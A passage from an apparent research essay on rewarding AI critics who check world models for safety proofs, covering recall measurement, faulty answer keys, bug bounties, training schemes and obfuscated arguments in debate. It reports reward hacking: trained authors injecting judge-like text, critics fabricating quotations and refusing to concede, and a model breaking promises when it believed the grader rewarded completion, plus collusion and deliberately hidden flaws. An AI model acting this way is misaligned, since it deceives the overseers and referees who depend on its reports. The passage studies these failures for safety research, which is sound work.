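To measure recall, researchers need to know which flaws exist, and the simplest way is to plant them. But McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs were easier to spot partly because OpenAI had collected only ones that a person had already caught. Neither set represents the mistakes that matter most to a safety proof, which are natural ones that nobody has noticed yet.

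Having AI systems plant the flaws brings other problems. When Verma tried this, the language models often changed text belonging to other citations or introduced unrelated defects, so Verma used fixed rules for the main study. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the flawed requests, then tested both models on the collection and used them as two of the three judges. They took precautions, including having each model review the other's requests. Two human annotators agreed with the judges' verdicts on detection 95 per cent of the time. The collection may still over-represent the kinds of mistakes those models generate.

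Researchers can instead list the flaws that people or earlier critics have found in real work. Such a list is rarely complete, and the gaps distort both measures. Suppose a world model has 20 real flaws, of which an earlier review found 10. A new critic files 12 reports. Eight match the list, two describe real but unlisted flaws, and two are wrong. Measured against the list, the critic's recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent. The list overstates its recall, which is actually 50 per cent, and understates its precision, which is actually 83 per cent.

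OpenAI's budget test measures recall against a list of problems that an earlier AI reviewer found, so a flaw that both the earlier and newer reviewers miss cannot lower the measured recall. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also cannot show whether any new findings are correct.

Human approval does not guarantee that every flaw has been found. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the report and agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked answers rated flawless without CriticGPT's help, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, but it shows that many of the answers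 rated flawless had serious faults.

### Wrong answer keys and divided judges

Even an expert-written answer key can be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used sets of physics problems. The physicists examined 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in one set, CritPt, and found errors in 21. One problem was to calculate the energy of a magnetic system, but its wording didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

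The physicists examined 308 apparent mistakes by AI models across the six sets. They attributed 194 to the problems or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the models. One problem was to find how long an electron was in flight, but it included no distance or timing data. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the time could not be determined. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the grader marked this correct response wrong. A grader using a faulty answer key could likewise mark a critic wrong for identifying a real flaw.

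GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt rose from 32.3 per cent before the audit to 87.5 per cent on the 54 problems that the physicists kept. Repairing the problems explains little of this rise, because the model already scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 original problems when the auditors graded its answers against their own solutions. The official solutions are not public, so it is hard to know exactly why the 32.3 and 82.6 per cent scores differ so much.

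In four of the six sets, the physicists reviewed only problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong, so they would have missed any case where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong key. Other audits, however, have found similar errors in other tests. Ansari and colleagues cite one by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in a well-known exam for AI systems were likely to be wrong. They also cite an audit of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, in which expert corrections substantially raised models' scores.

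Experts also disagree about whose mistake it was. Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the physics cases and gave different verdicts on 56. In 22 of those, they disagreed about whether the AI model was at fault at all. Both reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them agree more often.

Judging whether a critic's report is correct can take longer than expected. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Several times, Trębacz had dismissed a comment, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was correct. A study that gives its judges a few minutes per report will count some true reports as false alarms.

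### What carries over to world models

The results on code apply best to the parts of a world model that a critic can run. At the dam, these would include the slow gate and any internal contradictions. OpenAI's experience suggests that critics would have better recall and precision on such flaws if they had the full records and could run tests.

Claims that take documents and an engineer's judgement to check, such as the one about emergency releases upstream, are less like anything in the code studies. Feedback on them is also slower. OpenAI learns within days whether developers act on a comment, and later bugs reveal some of what the reviewer missed. A false limit on a river's inflow may cause no trouble for thirty years, so nobody can score critics on it in the meantime.

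The citation study is probably a better guide to this kind of work than the studies of code. Suppose that the dam's author cites the gate manufacturer's manual for a flow of 600 cubic metres a second, but the cited page gives the flow for a much deeper reservoir. The manual is real and the page covers the right subject, so the error resembles the wrong-page errors that models often missed. To help catch such errors, the review could require the critic to copy out the sentence that supports each assumption, and a simple program could confirm that the sentence is in the source.

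World models are also larger than most of the test material. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, but a flaw in a world model may appear only when someone combines two assumptions that are far apart in the model. The physics audit suggests that critics can also miss limiting cases. In all four attempts at one of the problems it still failed after the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a claim about superconductivity that breaks down in a limiting case, although the problem explicitly allowed that case. A worst-case safety proof can fail in such cases, so a critic needs to be good at finding them.

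We know of no direct test of language-model critics on a world model written for a safety proof, although one may exist. CriticAL and Agent2World come closest, but the missing variable in CriticAL's test was already in the data, and Agent2World's accuracy scores don't measure what share of the flaws its testers caught.

Researchers could test critics directly by using a detailed simulator in place of the real world. One AI system would write a simpler world model from limited data, and the critics would search it for flaws without seeing the simulator. The researchers could then compare the model with the simulator to see which errors the critics missed, and which of those would have made a safety proof false. This would give a usable figure for recall, at least for dangers the simulator's programmers thought to include.

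## How should critics be rewarded?

A scheme that rewards critics only for upheld reports, as in the review described earlier, must still specify how large the reward should be and what a critic should get for a false report or for finding nothing. These choices shape AI critics more than human ones. A badly paid human reviewer may still do careful work out of pride, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour nobody wanted.

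### Paying for every report

The simplest scheme is to award a fixed number of points, say 50, for each reported flaw. A critic of the dam's model can earn 50 points by pointing out that the author misspelled the river's name, and another 50 by inventing a landslide that no survey supports. Serious flaws take longer to find and earn the same number of points, so the critic has no reason to look for them.

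A critic can also earn more reward by reporting one flaw as many. Because of the slow gate, the model may predict wrongly on every day the gate opened, so a critic with thirty years of logs could report thousands of flaws. One remedy is to count reports as a single flaw if one repair resolves them all.

If the sponsor offers higher rewards in later rounds, when flaws are rarer, a critic that finds several flaws in the first round does best to save some for later. Paying only the first critic to report each flaw discourages this, because a rival may report the withheld flaws first.

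A critic and the author can collude in two ways. The author can insert an obvious error, tell the critic where it is and share the critic's 50-point reward. Deducting that reward from the author's score prevents this, since the pair then gain nothing overall. The author can also bribe the critic not to report a flaw. If the author would lose 1,000 points when the proof fails and the critic would earn 50 for reporting the flaw, any bribe between 50 and 1,000 points leaves both better off. Using several critics makes this more expensive, because the author has to bribe all of them.

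Rewarding only upheld reports stops some of these tricks, but it doesn't stop critics from inventing flaws. Suppose an upheld report earns 50 points, writing a false report uses computing worth 1 point, and the referee wrongly upholds one false report in 20. Each false report then earns 2.5 points on average, a net gain of 1.5, and the referee has to read about 20 of them for each one it upholds.

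### What happened to bug bounties

Software projects have long offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for confirmed vulnerabilities. The bounty for curl, a file-transfer tool, began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15 per cent of reports proved right, but from 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as AI-written reports arrived in large numbers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes this history in a series of posts that includes *The pressure* (2026).

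Reporters faced almost no penalty for false reports. The project asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but according to the Linux news site LWN, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could return the next day under new accounts. Reporters also exaggerated, and Stenberg complained that "every report is labeled critical".

Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By April the share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). This recovery is weaker evidence against bounties than it seems, because AI tools were improving at the same time and nearly all the new, better reports showed signs of AI use. Ruby, Node and Rails also kept paying during curl's worst year without a similar rise in reports.

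Good reports kept arriving at curl without any payment, but even honest critics can overload a referee. By May, these reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all working hours on them.

*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google also warned in March of AI-generated reports of imaginary or trivial bugs. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google now points researchers to other schemes, including one that pays for security improvements. A working improvement is harder to fake than a bug report, though someone still has to check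 it.

### When a report is worth filing

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding when OpenAI's code reviewer should comment. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

They attach no numbers to it, so the values here are invented. Suppose a real flaw costs 100 points if nobody catches it, checking a report costs 10, and a false alarm does a further 20 points of damage. If the report is correct with probability *P*, its value is

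100*P* − 10 − 20(1 − *P*) = 120*P* − 30,

which is positive when *P* is above 0.25.

The formula can also serve as a reward. The sponsor awards 90 points for an upheld report, which is the cost saved minus the cost of checking, and deducts 30 for a rejected one. If the referee rules correctly, the critic expects 90*P* − 30(1 − *P*) points, which again equals 120*P* − 30. The critic therefore expects to gain from exactly those reports that are worth checking.

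Suppose the flaw could make the dam fail, and preventing the failure is worth 100,000 points. The value of a warning becomes 100,020*P* − 30, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.0003. A critic still using the old threshold would not report a 10 per cent chance that the model omits a deadly flood, although by the formula that warning is worth nearly 10,000 points.

OpenAI deliberately accepted lower recall in its reviewer because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues recommend favoring recall for automatic checks during training, where catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. Favoring precision makes sense for ordinary code, but in a safety review it can suppress warnings of catastrophe.

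If every report only just cleared the lower threshold, the referee would have to examine about 3,300 reports to find one real flaw. A referee with time for 100 should rank reports by the probability that the flaw is real multiplied by the harm prevented, and start with the highest. If critics could set the harm figure themselves, they could justify almost any report by calling the flaw catastrophic, as curl's reporters did. Critics should therefore support a claim of catastrophe with evidence, such as a run of the corrected model in which the water passes 50 metres.

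Checkable witnesses make low thresholds more practical. If having a program check a report subtracts 0.1 points and a false alarm subtracts only 0.2, the threshold for the ordinary 100-point flaw drops from 0.25 to 0.003.

### What other schemes make profitable

Each alternative encourages something useful and opens a new way to cheat.

| Scheme | What it makes profitable | How critics can exploit it |
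|---|---|---|
| The critic gains whatever the author loses | Finding the author's weakest point | Attack sound work and never concede |
| Bounties that rise with severity | Looking for serious flaws | Exaggerate severity |
| Rewards for finding flaws that the sponsor planted | Searching everywhere, if planted flaws look natural | Learn the planter's habits and ignore other flaws |
| Rewards for second critics who refute reports | Checking reports before the referee does | Attack true reports |
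| Deposits that critics lose if a missed flaw surfaces | Reporting doubts | Turn down difficult reviews, or ignore flaws that will surface late |
| Scores for stating the probability that a flaw remains | Giving an honest estimate | Guess the usual rate without searching |

An AI scan of curl shows why severity should affect pay. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the scan produced 45 findings, of which the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The team downgraded the one finding that the scanner had rated medium severity. Following the advice in another finding would have created the vulnerability it described.

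*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of tiered payments at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A report had to show that the model violated its documentation and that the violation was significant. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

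Many participants sent in a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. Any language model sometimes goes wrong, so the judges wanted systematic failures. During the first day they began paying $50 for an interesting single case and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that hide their purpose to get round a model's safeguards), and many went for the $50. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

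The small payments did some good, however. One security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, persisted and eventually won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the $50 payments. AI critics don't get discouraged, but if a critic is never rewarded, reinforcement learning has no behavior to reinforce. Small rewards for partial success can help early in training, provided the sponsor caps the number for each kind of flaw.

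The judges saved time by applying quick checks first, and most reports failed at that stage. The system also logged every prompt, so participants could not hide the attempts on which the model behaved well. Even so, spot checks found reports whose arguments contradicted their own data. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that filters reporters by their record. For AI critics, reputation would have to be tied to the underlying model, or a bad critic could return under a new name, as curl's reporters did.

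Deposits work by making it risky for critics to withhold doubts. Suppose the sponsor uses the 90-point reward and 30-point deduction, and a critic also loses a 1,000-point deposit if a flaw it failed to report surfaces within a year. If every real flaw would surface in that time, the critic does better by reporting any doubt that has more than a 0.027 probability of being a real flaw. If only one in ten would surface, the threshold rises to 0.14. Deposits are therefore much better at drawing out doubts about a slow gate, which shows up daily, than about a once-in-a-century flood.

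### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the zero-sum scheme at Google DeepMind. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems as an author and to attack the solutions as a critic. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

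Without a critic, the author learned to trick the judge. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, the author's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one and 77.3 when an answer key replaced the judge. Its accuracy also stayed near the peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

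The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But conceding earned it almost no reward, and by the end it rarely conceded. It learned to point out steps that the author had skipped, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. The rewards had overridden the instructions, since a version instructed to argue against the author learned the same behaviour.

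Rewarding critics for improving the author's work can make them too cautious or too aggressive. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on school mathematics, rewarding them according to how the author's answer changed after criticism. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, or on how much it had improved, the critics became too cautious and left many errors unchallenged. Another reward gave 1 point if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and nothing otherwise. It made critics too aggressive, and they persuaded the author to abandon correct answers.

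A simple calculation suggests why. If a demand for changes always turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong, demanding changes would score higher on average under this last reward whenever the chance of an error exceeded one in six. *ReCrit* (2026) gives 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for leaving a right one intact, and it deducts 1 point for spoiling a right answer and 0.1 for leaving a wrong one. On the same assumption, the threshold rises to 59 per cent. That might suit a tutor, but it would be far too high for a critic checking a dam.

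Xi and colleagues did better by first training critics to judge whether the original answer was right, and only then adding a reward for improving it. But the training examples have to be balanced. *Critique to Verify* (2025) found that a model trained on unbalanced examples soon learned to call almost every solution wrong, and that an equal mix of right and wrong solutions fixed this. A sponsor who rewards critics for finding planted flaws should likewise include documents with none.

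Critics can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers and explain why. In 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices, the explanation was judged flawed because it was not similar enough to a human's. Some of those explanations may have been sound but different, but a model with two options can also guess right. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded models for matching the human's main points as well as for choosing correctly. When they measured the match by recall alone, the model padded its explanations with criticisms and eventually repeated the same ones, so they chose a measure that also takes precision into account.

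Another approach is to judge a critique by its results. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a model revises its answer several times after each critique, and the correct revisions are counted. Adding this count to the reward improved both the critiques and the answers. At the dam, this would mean checking whether repairing the model based on a report improves its predictions on new data.

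A different weakness of fixed critics is that the author learns to get past them. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes a likely fault in a program and an outside checker tests whether it is real. When the critic stopped learning, its tests became only small variations on earlier ones, and the author avoided them by writing simpler programs instead of fixing bugs. The final results differed only slightly, with 93.3 per cent of programs correct when the critic kept learning and 92.1 per cent when it did not.

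### Rewarding "I found nothing"

A critic that searches a sound model and finds no flaws has done useful work, but most of these schemes give it little or no reward. One solution is to ask each critic for the probability that a flaw remains and to score the answer once the truth is known. A scoring rule is called proper if the critic maximises its expected score by reporting its true estimate.

The Brier score, which began as a way to grade weather forecasts, is a proper scoring rule. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if a flaw turns up and 0 if none does. The critic could receive

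100 × (1 − (*q* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>) points.

Suppose a critic has searched the dam's documents, found nothing, and believes there is still a 20 per cent chance of a flaw.

| Stated probability | Points if a flaw turns up | Points if none does | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 20% | 36 | 96 | **84** |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 35 |

A critic that believes the probability is *b* and reports *q* expects to lose 100 × (*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>) points, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes. If critics were instead rewarded for a plain verdict of "flawed" or "sound", one that thinks a flaw has a 20 per cent chance and one that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance would both answer "sound", and the referee could not tell them apart.

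A proper score does not guarantee a thorough search. Suppose one in five models has a flaw. A critic that knows this can state a 20 per cent chance of a flaw without reading anything and expect 84 points. If it searches, and has an even chance of finding any flaw that exists, it can state 100 per cent when it finds one and 11 per cent when it doesn't. This raises its expected score by only 7 points, to 91, and the critic will skip the search if the computing costs more than those points are worth. The sponsor can multiply the scores until searching is worthwhile.

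Scoring forecasts also requires someone to establish whether they were right, which could take decades for a dam. The sponsor could pick some reviews at random, pay for a much deeper investigation of each, and score the forecasts against the findings. Critics would then be predicting what the investigators will find, which is not quite the same as predicting whether a flaw exists. The bounty for reporting a flaw also has to be large enough that no critic gains by concealing one and forecasting its discovery.

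### Why the referee limits every scheme

A critic's reward can depend only on what the referee decides. Let *t* be the chance that the referee upholds a report of a real flaw and *f* the chance that it upholds a report of an invented one. If an upheld report earns 90 and a rejected one loses 30, reporting a real flaw earns 120*t* − 30 on average and reporting an invented one earns 120*f* − 30. The difference is 120(*t* − *f*).

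Larger rewards and deductions magnify that difference, but if the referee can't tell real flaws from invented ones, *t* equals *f* and the difference is zero. Inventing a flaw earns points on average whenever *f* exceeds 0.25, not counting the effort of writing the report. A low *t* is just as harmful. If the referee doesn't understand rivers and rejects every report about upstream dams, the critic loses 30 points for each true one, and training will teach it to stop looking for flaws there.

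The referee's average accuracy can be misleading, because a critic in training will drift towards the false reports that the referee is most likely to uphold. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic began to make up quotations from the author's solutions and emphasise its claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the author reply made the judge's rulings more reliable, although the author's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. This gives some support to rewarding second critics for refuting reports. Even with the stronger judge, the researchers had to limit the length of critiques, because the critic won almost every time without a limit.

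Another experiment used an answer key to reward the critic for telling the truth. The critic learned well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise a flaw and still be unable to convince the judge of it.

Other schemes have the same problem, because the referee still has to decide whether a refutation succeeds, whether a forecast came true, and, before a critic loses its deposit, whether the flaw it missed was real. Planting flaws comes closest to avoiding this, because the sponsor knows the answer in advance, but critics are then rewarded only for finding the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. Checkable witnesses help more widely, because they leave less to the referee's judgement.

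Training on the referee's rulings may also teach a critic to care about the rulings themselves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

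A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. None of these models was a critic, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But critics trained on a referee's rulings face the same pressure.

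A critic of this kind would report flaws honestly as long as it believed the referee wanted them, so ordinary tests would not distinguish it from a sincere one. If it believed the referee disliked criticism of the sponsor's favourite assumptions, it might leave out flaws in those assumptions. Researchers could test for this with the same method. They would train one copy of a critic on documents describing a referee who welcomes such criticism and another on documents describing one who resents it, then give both the same flawed world model and compare their reports.

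## Can a flaw be hidden where no critic can find it?

Yes, and the author may not know where it is either. A skilled, honest and well-rewarded critic can have good reason to think a world model is wrong and still be unable to say which assumption is at fault. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this difficulty while testing debate, in which two sides argue before a judge, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, but neither can feasibly find the error, and the judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one.

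### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported experiments in which both the debaters and the judges were people. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could not just work out the answers themselves.

The debates were recursive: a debater supported an answer with several smaller claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. This continued until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Dishonest debaters could at first dodge questions or change what their words meant, which the researchers countered with a fixed format and a form of cross-examination. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, and could apparently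 construct such arguments for every physics question they studied.

Their recipe starts with an answer to defend. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

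Formal logic shows why this hides the error. Suppose an author has to defend the false claim *F*, that the water behind a dam never passes 50 metres. The author picks a statement *A* that seems as likely as not, such as "the upstream operator never releases water in a storm", then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but a critic has to know whether *A* is true to tell which. If the operator does release water in storms, *A* is false. If not, *A* is true and "if *A*, then *F*" is false.

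The author can split any claim *X* again by picking another uncertain statement *B* and claiming both "if *B*, then *X*" and "if that conditional is true, then *X*". If *X* is true, both new claims are true, and if *X* is false, exactly one of them is false. Ten rounds of splitting a false claim produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and the author never has to learn which. An AI author rewarded for finished proofs could drift into something similar by repeatedly choosing plausible assumptions that help the proof.

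### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who has to argue that it is prime picks some number *X* and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and it has none above *X* except itself.

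The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably tell which range contained a factor could keep halving the range until they found the factor. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest side's proof, which relies on the primality test, must have a mistake somewhere too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test, so nobody should expect the dishonest side's mistake to have been found. They found no similar way to tell the two sides apart in the physics arguments. Honest arguments also grew long and depended on every step. In two honest examples, less than half of the argument came to about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest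 side. A judge who checks steps at random finds all of them right in an honest argument and almost all of them right in an obfuscated one.

### A thousand assumptions

A world model covering every dam on a river could easily rest on 1,000 assumptions about inflows, gates, seepage, sensors and operators. If the safety proof needs all of them, one false assumption invalidates it. If only one is false, a referee with time to check 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent if ten are false, and 93 per cent if fifty are. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false assumption, the referee would have to check 950.

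If a model has 1,000 assumptions, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent. A critic can then fairly say that the model is probably wrong, even though every assumption is well supported. The same would be true of a model written by a careful and honest author.

How much this matters depends on the critic's evidence. For the slow gate, the operating log is a short witness that proves the flaw and locates it. Other evidence proves only that there is an error somewhere, such as a model predicting that 2 per cent more water leaves the river basin each year than the gauges record. The referee can reject the model on that evidence, and the author then has to find the fault. Obfuscation is most effective when the critic can offer the referee only its experience, such as having seen many models of this size go wrong.

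Safety proofs are especially vulnerable to hidden flaws because they often concern disasters that have never happened. For example, a flood model's yearly totals may balance perfectly even though the model is wrong about the worst flood in a thousand years.

A model is most vulnerable when every assumption is essential, when nobody can test an assumption or a group of assumptions separately, and when its structure differs from the way experts understand the subject. Barnes and Christiano stress this last point. An expert may recognise a wrong answer at once through concepts learned from long experience, but those concepts may not help to find the bad step in an argument that is structured differently. Safety margins make a model less vulnerable. In the repaired dam, the level peaks at 49.72 metres, so errors have to add 2.8 million cubic metres of water before the proof fails, and a single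 small mistake is not enough.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids obfuscation by making the author write out the entire argument in steps that a human can judge. But that argument may be far too long to write.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes the critic's task. The author (the "prover" in the paper) states an answer, and the critic (the "estimator") gives the probability that it is right. The author breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the critic gives a probability for each. The author then picks one sub-claim and says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a human judge decides the last one.

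Here the critic only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt, rather than find the false step as in ordinary recursive debate, and the author has to find a mistake in the critic's probabilities. If the author says a probability is too low, its reward is the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that probability. If it says the probability is too high, the sign is reversed. The critic loses whatever the author gains. Before the last round, no judge has ruled on the truth, so the reward depends on whether the critic's probability for a claim fits its probabilities for the sub-claims. The author also gets a small initial reward, which increases with how much the critic's initial estimate favours the author's answer.

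Suppose a claim about the dam needs four assumptions and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The critic gives the claim a probability of 0 and each assumption a probability of 75 per cent. The author picks an assumption and says that 75 per cent is too low. Three times out of four the assumption is true and the author gains 0.25, and one time out of four it is false and the author loses 0.75. The average gain is zero, and it is also zero if the author says "too high", so the author gains nothing from having hidden the error.

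If all four assumptions are true and the critic states the same probabilities, the author gains 0.25 every time. An honest author can therefore punish a critic for groundless doubt, but the punishment shrinks as the number of essential assumptions grows.

| Assumptions, all essential | Critic's probability for each | Author's average payoff if one is false | Author's payoff if all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
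| 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0 | 0.001 |

Suppose the opening payment is 0.0625. With four assumptions, a critic facing a true claim would lose 0.0625 by admitting it and 0.25 by doubting it, so it does better to admit it. With 1,000 assumptions, it would lose only 0.001 by doubting the claim, so it does better to doubt a claim it knows is true.

### What stability demands, and what the theorem proves

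Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if shifting the probability of each sub-claim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*. *ρ* equals *n* when a conclusion needs all of *n* sub-claims, but it can be far smaller when the conclusion needs only a majority. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, someone has to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

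The opening reward is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. The 0.0625 in the example is the value for *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 1. For 1,000 essential assumptions, with *d* still 1, the formula gives one millionth, which would leave almost no reward to train on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest author earns at least the opening payment on average, whatever the critic does, if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. They also prove that for any strategy a dishonest author adopts, some critic can hold the author's average payoff to roughly the opening payment multiplied by the share of questions the author answers correctly. That critic needs somewhat more computation than the author but doesn't have to solve the intractable problem of finding the error. So if training reaches the right equilibrium, the author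 answers nearly all questions correctly.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The critic's computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so the author has to break each claim into only a few sub-claims at a time. The theorem's original version defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed the error. The corrected text is dated July 2026.

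An honest author whose only argument is unstable will lose, because the protocol cannot distinguish that author from a dishonest one. The stability condition therefore limits the protocol's usefulness, but the protection against dishonest authors does not depend on it.

### A floor on the number of checks

Three months after the correction, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The critic first calculates *ρ*, the sensitivity of the author's breakdown, and the author loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. If the main claim is false, each pick has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of selecting a false sub-claim. For every question, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy for each side, whatever the other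 does.

When *ρ* is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better, whatever its rules of debate, if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate claims, a checker must ask for at least 900 verdicts to be right 95 per cent of the time, even with an honest critic's help.

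This is a problem for safety proofs, which usually need all their assumptions. The author can support the inflow limit with several independent kinds of evidence, such as gauge readings, old flood marks and rainfall records, so that one bad source does little damage. But the proof still needs the inflow limit and every other assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical claims and saving debate for less precise ones. Computers already check the deductions in a safety proof, so the remaining problem is the number of essential assumptions that no program can check.

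### How much has changed?

Barnes praised the 2025 work but argued, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that it should not much change anyone's view of how serious the original problem is. That problem was how to tell sound large arguments from obfuscated ones, since it had always been possible to reject both. Barnes noted that the new protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agreed, and Brown-Cohen and Irving concede in their post that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a safety plan that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the month before the post, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things it needs, and the new protocol supplies one only where stable arguments exist.

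Barnes also gave reasons for hope. The recipe might not work for every false claim. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have missed better arguments that drew on independent lines of evidence. Researchers might also learn to recognise arguments in which the debaters could easily find a flaw if there was one.

The result is more useful than Barnes's comment suggests for a referee deciding whether to trust a safety proof, because wrongly approving a dam is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. But the protection depends on the critic knowing what the author knows. When a reader asked what happens if the author knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't, Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that the critic should see the author's reasoning or context. If the author is a much stronger model, it can deliberately hide a flaw that the critic will miss.

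### Attempts to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to play the prover and the estimator. The models worked on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final sub-claims.

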